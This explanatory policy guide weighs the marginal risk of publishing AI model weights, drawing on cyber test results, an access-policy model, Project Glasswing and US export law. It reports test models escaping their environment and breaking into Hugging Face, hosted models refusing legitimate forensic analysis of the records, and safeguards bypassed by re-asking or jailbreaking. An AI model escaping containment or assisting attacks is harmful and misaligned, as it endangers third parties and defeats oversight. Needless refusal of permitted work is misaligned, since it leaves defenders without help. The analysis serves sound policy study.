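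This was a good test of marginal risk because it included the substitutes as well as the model. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and a state could put more into the training than OpenAI's researchers did. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million. The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025, so a developer that published a much stronger model today could not rely on it.

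The best recent evidence on open models comes from government testers. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, though it lagged behind the leading American ones. In 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

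Kimi K3 has stronger cyber capabilities than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint tests run before Moonshot published the model's weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the final stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest comparison models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

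K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 steps and finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, according to Tabbit's *In a scoped cyber assessment it beat GLM-5.2, but ACE was 0/41* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the official results. GLM-5.2 usually stalled at around step 11.

These models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers. The Decoder reports that K3 helped with attacks without refusing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer software, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

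Removing the safeguards would therefore change these scores very little, though further training might change them more. AISI did not try to improve the open models it tested and thinks its results slightly understate their ability. Both AISI and CAISI tested K3 as a hosted service, where they could not alter the weights. A state that fine-tuned K3 for hacking might do noticeably better, but the public results don't show how much better.

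The strongest claims for GLM-5.3 come from its developer, Zhipu. According to Axios, Zhipu reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu also reported that GLM-5.3 ranked behind only those two on ExploitBench among the models it tested. Independent results are weaker but still serious, with Epoch AI placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

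### Step 5: check what else the rival needs

Of the other things a rival needs before it can use a model, computers are the most obvious constraint for the largest open ones. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies use to run AI models, has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs about $40,000, according to Zhang:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips

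35 × $40,000 = $1.4 million

Storing each weight in half a byte reduces this to 18 chips and $720,000, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. These are minimum figures for a single copy of the model, and they leave out the memory it needs while it runs, as well as the servers, networking and power.

A state can easily afford this, but a single military unit may not have the chips. The PLA laboratory that planned to run "DeepSeek-70B" had 16 Nvidia chips in mind. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, K3 would not fit on them even at half a byte per weight. A rival short of chips because of export controls could rent them abroad, or use a large model to train a smaller one, as DeepSeek did with R1.

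Once a rival has the computers, using the model is cheap. AISI estimated that an attack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. At GLM-5.2's price, $10 million would pay for more than 200,000 attempts.

A model adds least when the rival lacks something other than information or programming effort, such as data, people or equipment. These matter more for some aims than others. A hacking service that wants a ministry's email already has trained staff and can practise on copies of the software. An army that wants to jam radars needs accurate measurements of the other side's equipment, which are usually secret. Biological weapons require hands-on laboratory skill that people rarely learn from written instructions, and Zhang cites research that identifies this as a main constraint on past weapons programmes.

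### Step 6: check how exposed the releaser's own systems are

A rival's new ability threatens the releaser only if it works against something the releaser depends on. For an American developer, this includes government networks, hospitals, power companies, makers of widely used software, and the systems of allies and partners. Researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports.

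How long a flaw stays open matters as much as how many systems have it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between when a repair to the Firefox browser's code is published and when the update reaches users' computers. The model used the published repairs to build working one-click attacks for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten the delay, but even with no delay, a hospital that installs updates twice a year would remain exposed for months.

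The reviewer can compare these repair times with the head start the release would give a rival. Suppose a release gives a rival a hacking ability seven months early. If the most important systems can be fixed in two weeks, most of that head start is useless. If they take a year to fix, the rival can use all seven months. Military equipment, such as the Soviet radars in the stealth case, often takes even longer to fix.

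Many Chinese browsers use the same V8 engine as Chrome, so a Chinese developer that releases a model good at exploiting V8 also endangers Chinese users. Countries that use the same software share much of the risk from such a model, whichever of them releases it.

### How estimates go wrong

Reviewers can overrate a substitute by looking at short tests. GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models on CyberGym, which measures one skill on known flaws, but it trailed them by more than half a year on Epoch's broader hacking index. The gap between models grows on long tasks, in which a model has to keep to a plan through many setbacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the commercial testing company Irregular, found K3 much steadier than GLM-5.2 on long attacks, although K3 solved none of the hardest set. A reviewer who counted GLM-5.2 as an adequate substitute for the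 best closed models would have underestimated what publishing one of those models would add.

An estimate can also understate what a release adds. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's products successful. If a rival wants to do ordinary software work, such as building a planning tool, an open model may already be good enough, and its distance from the best model hardly matters.

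Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. K3's failure to take full control through any of the 41 V8 flaws sounds conclusive, but a model that succeeded 7% of the time would still fail all 41 about once in 20 such tests. Its single success in ten attempts at the simulated company network sounds unimpressive for the same reason that it should worry a defender: a state can try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

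1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A real network would have defenders who might notice the failed attempts, so this overstates the danger to a well-guarded target. It is more accurate for a poorly guarded one.

Developers can sometimes establish that a model is dangerous, but testing cannot establish that one is safe, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that extensive tests had not ruled out the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang. Developers can partly compensate for this uncertainty by monitoring how people use a hosted model, but they cannot do so once its weights are public.

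Reviewers can also mistake an average lag for a guarantee. If the average wait for a substitute is six months, the rate λ in Commey's formula is 2 per year, and the chance that a rival still has no substitute after six months is

e^(−2 × 0.5) ≈ 37%

The real chance is probably lower, because developers improve their models steadily rather than finding substitutes at random. But a developer that waited six months and published, assuming its rivals had caught up, could easily be wrong about a particular skill.

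The past lag may also be a poor guide to the next one. AISI measured it on models that had matched the closed frontier of late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a public analysis of test scores, reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score. A developer deciding whether to publish a model like Fable 5 needs to estimate that longer, unknown wait.

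Estimates of marginal risk can mislead even when each one is correct. Each new open model adds only a little to the last one, so a reviewer can approve every release. K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and several more steps of that size would bring open models to the level of the American models that government testers found far more dangerous. Developers would then have released, in small steps, capabilities that none of them would have released all at once. To notice this, a reviewer needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what a rival could do with the open models of a year ago, as well as with the latest open model.

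## Choosing between withholding, hosted access, early access for defenders and open weights

After estimating how much a model would add to a rival's abilities, a developer must choose whether to keep the model private, sell hosted access to it, give selected defenders early access, or publish its weights.

Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling its answers, though they may still steal the weights, and it does nothing for defenders. Hosted access leaves the provider in control, so customers depend on both the provider and its government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June 2026 directive, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Early access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool, if the developer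 picks the right defenders and they work quickly. Open weights are available to every defender, including those no developer would think to invite, but also to every attacker, and the release cannot be undone.

### Who gets a substitute first

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model or admits approved users. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey does not treat complete withholding as a separate case.

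His model has three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, will look for a substitute if they can't get the AI model. Opportunistic attackers will mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include software maintainers, hospitals and small firms. While the developer restricts the AI model, adversaries find substitutes at the yearly rate λS and defenders at the rate λD.

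Each rate covers every route to a substitute, and the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose a rival would wait four months on average for a comparable open model (a rate of 3 per year) and would need a year on average to distil one (a rate of 1 per year). The combined rate is 4 per year, so the rival would wait three months on average for a substitute by either route.

Commey then measures how much time each group spends with the ability, counting later years for less by a discount rate ρ. The adversaries' advantage under restriction is

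(1/ρ) × [λS/(λS + ρ) − λD/(λD + ρ)]

Because x/(x + ρ) rises with x, this is positive exactly when λS > λD. Withholding a model therefore gives adversaries more time with the ability than it gives defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At his illustrative values (λS = 0.95, λD = 0.70, ρ = 0.35), adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90.

The difference between λS and λD comes from theft, distillation, fake accounts and private development, which few hospitals would attempt, and from the cost of running the largest models. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. The measured lag between closed and open models does not by itself make λS larger than λD, because a spy agency and a hospital can download a new open model on the same day.

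Release may be the wrong choice even when adversaries would find a substitute sooner than defenders (λS > λD). Commey gives an example with λS = 2 and λD = 0.5, where the ability is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. A year after release, it has added 0.68 units of capability for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders, although defenders would have waited longer for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers gain the most relative to what they had, because they would hardly have looked for a substitute.

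### How the four policies rank

Commey compares the policies by adding up the benefits of access and subtracting three kinds of harm. One grows with the gap between adversaries' and defenders' abilities, another comes from opportunistic misuse, and the third is a one-off penalty for irreversible losses, which he sets at zero for controlled access and above zero for open weights. The scores have meaning only within the model, where a less negative score is better.

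| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of 2,048 cases in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

We can conclude little from the length of the best window, because Commey capped the window at two years and the best one is close to that limit.

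The good scores for open weights depend heavily on the safeguards. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though a skilled user can remove them. He does not report the threshold, but his formulas imply that, with the other baseline values unchanged, safeguarded open weights beat controlled access only when the safeguards deter more than about 42% of that misuse. If they deter none, controlled access ranks first. The joint British and American tests found that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing, so a reviewer of a release like K3 should not assume anything near 62%.

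The shares in the table are how often each policy wins across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, within ranges Commey chose. He warns against reading them as probabilities. Controlled access wins 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes has a smaller effect. Controlled access wins 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. Within these ranges, a reviewer would learn more by estimating how many unskilled attackers a release would equip than by refining estimates of how soon a state will catch up.

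The ranges matter as much. Controlled access won 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed all of them and 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The 43.6% figure reflects the choice of ranges, so it is weak evidence for open release.

Commey, the paper's only author, assumed its inputs because nobody has measured them. He lists six missing quantities, including how long skilled adversaries take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. He also keeps the order of the benefits fixed, so open weights bring more general benefit than controlled access except at the edge of the widest range, where the two are equal.

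A more serious omission for this subject is relative power between states. The model's planner belongs to no country. It adds up everyone's gains and losses and puts no value on one state's lead over another. The model represents everything a rival might do as a gap between adversaries and defenders, which defenders close by deploying protection. That works for software, which defenders can patch, but not for a rival army's better logistics.

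### Whether defenders can use a head start

A defender-first window protects only those who finish their repairs before two other events: the rival's discovery of a substitute and the public release. If selected defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the rival if the window never closed. The second lowers that chance because the window does close.

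Commey's baseline of λS = 0.95 per year means that the rival waits more than a year on average, while Epoch AI and AISI have measured lags of about four to seven months. The following illustration, which is not Commey's, treats the measured lag as the rival's average wait, so λS is 3 per year for a four-month lag and about 1.7 for a seven-month lag. It keeps his μ of 2.5, which means that defenders take nearly five months on average.

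| Window and defenders' speed | Rival waits 4 months on average | Rival waits 7 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year, μ = 2.5 | 43% | 52% |
| One year, μ = 2.5 | 45% | 58% |
| Half a year, μ = 5 | 61% | 72% |

Doubling the length of the early-access window helps much less than doubling the defenders' speed. A developer that wants the window to work should therefore put more effort into helping recipients install repairs than into negotiating a later release date. Commey recommends tying the end of the window to milestones, such as tested patches, rather than a date.

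The formula treats the rival's wait as random, which makes an early substitute fairly likely. If a substitute always took exactly four months, 57% of defenders would finish in time. With a seven-month wait and a half-year window, the figure would be 71%. The true chance probably lies between the random-wait and fixed-wait results. Both calculations leave out theft from the defenders, a risk that grows with each organisation the developer admits.

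### Project Glasswing

The largest test of early access for defenders began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling it. According to Nolan (2026), the company feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The recipients included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for defenders. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed the time, since other companies would soon have similar models.

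The roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that about 91% were real.

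Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Counting flaws of every severity, it had reported 1,596 and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws already fixed. It also noted that the usual 90-day period before disclosure had barely begun.

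In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck checked the records nearly five months after Glasswing's launch. He counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, a difference he could not reconcile. Severity was also lower than the company's headline suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

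These counts allow a rough estimate of μ for volunteer maintainers, though neither Garrity nor Commey makes one. Suppose the average flaw had been with its maintainer for two and a half months when Garrity counted. Then 202 fixes imply a rate of about 0.45 per year and 421 fixes a rate of about 1, both well below Commey's 2.5. With a half-year window and a four-month average wait for the rival, a maintainer would finish in time in about 10% of cases at the lower rate and 20% at the higher. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product, which uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

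The value of giving defenders early access also depends on how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, called Project Glasswing a public-relations success and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also found "something fishy" in the data and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details. AISI's tests support Anthropic on a related skill, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A model can be better at attacking than at finding flaws, so Schneier and Anthropic could both be right.

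Anthropic later weakened the case for a long window. The Next Web reports that when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company called the order disproportionate and said the ability that prompted it was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is consistent with what Anthropic did in April if rivals had caught up by June, but in that case the window was useful for only about two months.

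Glasswing also never ended the way Commey's window does. By June, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 is the same model without the safety filters, according to ORF Middle East. The company has not published the weights of either. It extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and on 6 October it moved the members into a permanent system with three levels of access. The head start became tiered hosted access. This is probably the better approach for developers to copy, because it lets them withdraw access from anyone who misuses it.

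### The case for open weights

The main security argument for openness is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Microsoft and dozens of other companies made this argument in a joint statement on 24 July 2026. They added that relying on a few closed models exposes everyone to a few points of failure, and conceded that modified copies of open weights are hard to trace. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign.

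The signatories have commercial reasons to favour open weights. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft rents out servers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI, which earn more from closed models, supported the statement but did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia formed three days later to share security tools. Commey notes that a company that sells hosted access may restrict its models more than is good for society, while one that gains from wide adoption may release too much because others bear the harm from misuse.

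Supporters of openness rely heavily on an incident from the same month. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, leaving records of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's security team sent the records to commercial hosted models for analysis, but these refused because the records contained working attack code and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then analysed the records with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so no stolen passwords left the company.

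ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, concludes from the case that any list of approved defenders will leave out some future victims, since Hugging Face did not qualify for Glasswing. This is hard to dispute. It also argues that most countries should build their defences on open models, because a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has almost no chance of an invitation. ORF Middle East names Fable 5 among the models that refused, but Commey notes that Hugging Face did not name the providers.

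The incident supports a narrower claim than the signatories make. The investigators needed a model they could run themselves, and GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it trailed the best closed models by months. The incident is therefore evidence for having a capable open model available, but not for publishing the strongest one. Commey adds that nothing in the record suggests that publishing weights would have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and preparing a tested self-hosted model as a fallback.

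Another argument for open weights is that universities, start-ups and governments abroad will build on Chinese models if American companies keep theirs closed. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American releases would probably not slow China but would send the world's developers to Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Licences are part of the reason. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese ones had highly permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Just Security concedes that downloads do not show what people use.

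This argument is about influence and trade, and a Chinese official could make the same case for Chinese models if American models were the popular ones. It is a good reason to publish useful general models but a poor reason to publish one with unusually strong hacking ability, which foreign users such as a university in Jakarta do not need.

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would help developers plan, but it would also put pressure on the evaluators to approve a model by a set date.

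### The case for restriction

A developer that mistakenly restricts a model can still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. This is the best argument for caution when the estimates are uncertain, as they usually are. The argument weakens over time, because a delay that lasts until every rival has a substitute has hurt defenders and achieved nothing.

Restricting access also hinders unskilled attackers more than it hinders states, which have other ways to get a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski report that one attempt at a realistic simulated attack on a company cost about £65 with the best public model of early 2026, though no public model finished the attack. In July the security company Sysdig described ransomware that an AI agent ran from start to finish, starting with a known flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far have used old weaknesses such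 as unpatched systems and default passwords, so ordinary security still stops many of them.

Dario Amodei, replying to the joint statement, rejected a ban on open weights as a category. In Anthropic's July statement, he asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and for the results to be used to decide whether open models are riskier. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China would be in danger too. Until such an agreement exists, one country's testing requirements would bind only its own developers.

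The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) covers the competition between states that Commey's model leaves out. Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, but he worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. Openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities would bring competitors closer, so a developer that paused for safety would lose its lead. The race could become so close that any developer using a safety measure that took time would lose. He did not think that sharing safety techniques or being open about goals would create this problem.

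A developer that publishes its strongest weights immediately gives up its whole lead over open models. Such a release is a loss for the country that is ahead, even if no attacker ever uses the model, but a gain for the country behind. This is one reason Chinese and American laboratories weigh openness differently.

Glasswing is the best evidence so far on whether wide release of a model with strong hacking skills would help attackers or defenders more. For the newest models it supports Amodei's doubts about the defenders, because finding flaws became easy well before fixing them did. It says little about models that are no stronger than ones already available to download. For those, Commey's formula for a state that already has an adequate substitute is the relevant test. Safeguarded open release then beats control when

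Δb + ΔhD − Δm > ρ × ΔI

Here Δb is the added general benefit per year, ΔhD is the harm that defenders prevent with the model, Δm is the added opportunistic misuse, and ΔI is the added one-off loss. The state's own gain is zero, so it does not appear.

### A fictional release review

In this invented example, Marlowe Labs, an American developer, has finished Heron, a coding model that is unusually good at attacking industrial controllers. These are the small computers that run pumps and switches in water and power plants. Marlowe's sales team wants to publish the weights because engineering firms abroad are building on Chinese models, but a committee of five has to decide.

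The three threats are Country A, a large hostile state with its own AI laboratories; Country B, which downloads what others publish; and criminal gangs that extort utilities. Two engineers remove Heron's refusals in an afternoon and train it further for two weeks. It then takes control of 14 of 40 test controllers, compared with 3 for the best downloadable model after the same training. On ordinary coding, Heron is only slightly better than that model.

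The committee expects a comparable open model in eight months on average, a rate of 1.5 per year for Country B and the gangs. Country A could also build or distil one, which adds a rate of 1 and makes its total 2.5. Few utilities have staff who could use an open model, so the committee gives them a rate of 0.5. Half a year after publication, by the formula q × e^(−λt), Heron would still add this much of its full value q:

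| Group | Rate per year | Share of q still added | Usefulness (q) | Added capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2.5 | 29% | 1 | 0.29 |
| Country B and gangs | 1.5 | 47% | 1 | 0.47 |
| Utilities | 0.5 | 78% | 0.3 | 0.23 |

The sales team points to the 78%. The engineers reply that a utility cannot protect a pump with an attack tool, because it needs a patch from the controller's manufacturer and a shutdown to install it. They set the tool's usefulness to utilities at 0.3, and the advantage disappears. One member thinks 0.3 is too low, but the committee works out that utilities would need a score of about 0.6 to match Country B, and nobody argues for a figure that high.

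The committee next considers giving defenders Heron for six months and then publishing the weights. Six manufacturers supply most controllers, but utilities install patches at yearly shutdowns, so full repair takes about a year on average (μ = 1). Against Country A, a typical utility has a 24% chance of finishing in time. Disconnecting controllers from the internet and blocking known attack commands takes about three months (μ = 4), which raises the chance to 59%. The committee decides against promising a date for publishing the weights because it could not safely keep that promise.

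The committee rejects keeping Heron private because the manufacturers need it. It also considers whether Country A's army would gain from Heron's general coding ability, which the formula does not cover. It records this gain as small because existing open models are nearly as good at ordinary coding.

Marlowe will sell hosted access to Heron with filters that block attacks on controllers. The six manufacturers, two national security centres for utilities and the emergency-response teams of allied countries will get the unfiltered version as soon as lawyers have checked the export rules. Marlowe will also pay for engineers to help utilities with the three-month measures. It will publish the weights of Heron Mini, a smaller version, so that engineering firms abroad can build on it and investigators can run it on records they can't send to anyone. After the same further training, Heron Mini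 took control of 3 controllers, no more than the best open model did. Because small increases can add up, the committee also notes that the best open model of a year earlier took control of only 1.

When the member who wanted full publication asks what would change the decision, the committee agrees to reopen it if another open model takes control of at least 10 of the 40 test controllers, if the quick protections reach 80% of sites, or if anyone steals the weights. The committee will meet again in three months regardless, because it estimates a 46% chance that Country A will have a substitute by then.

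## Checking what export-control law allows

An American developer that has chosen how to release a model or tool also needs to know whether the release requires a government licence. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department has separate rules for items designed for military use.

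BIS keeps a list of controlled items and the countries for which each one needs a licence. Companies can usually export an unlisted item without a licence, unless they know that it will reach a banned user, such as Chinese military intelligence, or serve a banned purpose. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence.

Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. BIS calls this a "deemed export".

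### Published weights

The Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology or software that is already public. Under section 734.7, something is published once anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library or a public website. Model weights that anyone can download fit this description, so Meta needed no licence to offer Llama 2 for download, even though Chinese military researchers could get it too. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exemption reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

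The exemption does not cover weights shared only with vetted researchers. Those weights are not published, so sending them abroad is an export. Acceptable-use terms like those on Amazon's Ergo probably do not affect whether a model counts as published, because they restrict how people use it without stopping them from passing it on. A licence that forbade redistribution might affect it. The exemption also does not cover every service connected with a published model. For example, an American engineer would need a licence to help a Chinese military-intelligence unit fine-tune published weights.

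The exemption is a regulation, so BIS could narrow it without Congress. BIS has already done this for some encryption software and for files for 3D-printing guns, which stay export-controlled even when posted online. It could do the same for weights with dangerous abilities, but the government would probably have to defend the change in court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code violated a mathematician's freedom of speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

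### Private weights and the rule of January 2025

A file of private weights probably counts as "technology" under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A developer that copies the file to a server in Singapore has exported it, and one that lets a foreign engineer in California work with it has probably made a deemed export. Whether either export needs a licence depends mostly on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has listed weights as a controlled item.

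In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited exports of advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The new category, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It excluded open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open model. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time.

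The exemption for weaker closed models made sense in terms of marginal risk, because a rival that can download a better model gains little from stealing a worse one. The exemption for open weights was harder to justify. A laboratory with a model far ahead of its competitors would have needed a licence to send the weights to companies in many countries, but could have published them for everyone, including those companies, without one.

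Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including category 4E091, on 19 November 2026. The repeal also ended a provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

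American law has no general control on model weights as of December 2026. A developer can send private weights to most foreign customers without a licence, but must still check that the user and purpose are not banned. It must also check whether the model counts as a hacking tool, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has separate control categories for software specially designed to create or control intrusion programs. A general coding model probably does not meet that definition, but one trained specifically to attack computers might.

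### The June 2026 directive on hosted models

The leading case for hosted models is the June 2026 directive. In response, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not quickly identify foreign users. The episode began when an Amazon researcher found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The administration feared that attackers could use the method to find flaws in software.

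Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected strongly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the suspected jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence, and in a demonstration it reviewed, it found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It warned that applying the same standard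 to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic's account is self-interested, and Commerce did not publish the evidence that might have rebutted it. But the government could not realistically make release conditional on stopping every jailbreak, and Anthropic had acknowledged at Fable's launch that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. The government therefore had to judge how much a partial jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, as Anthropic claimed, the partial jailbreak added very little.

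The restrictions ended in stages:

- On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.
- On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed off.
- On 1 July, the day after Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, Fable 5 returned worldwide with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*.

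The episode affected more than one company, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that Commerce never published any part of the directive in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Lawyers at other companies learned its terms from Bloomberg, which printed the letter on 16 June.

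### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Commerce had never before treated access to a hosted model as an export, and most legal analysts who have published on the question doubt that it can. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

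BIS had also told companies for years that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. Members of Congress have proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests they thought BIS lacked it.

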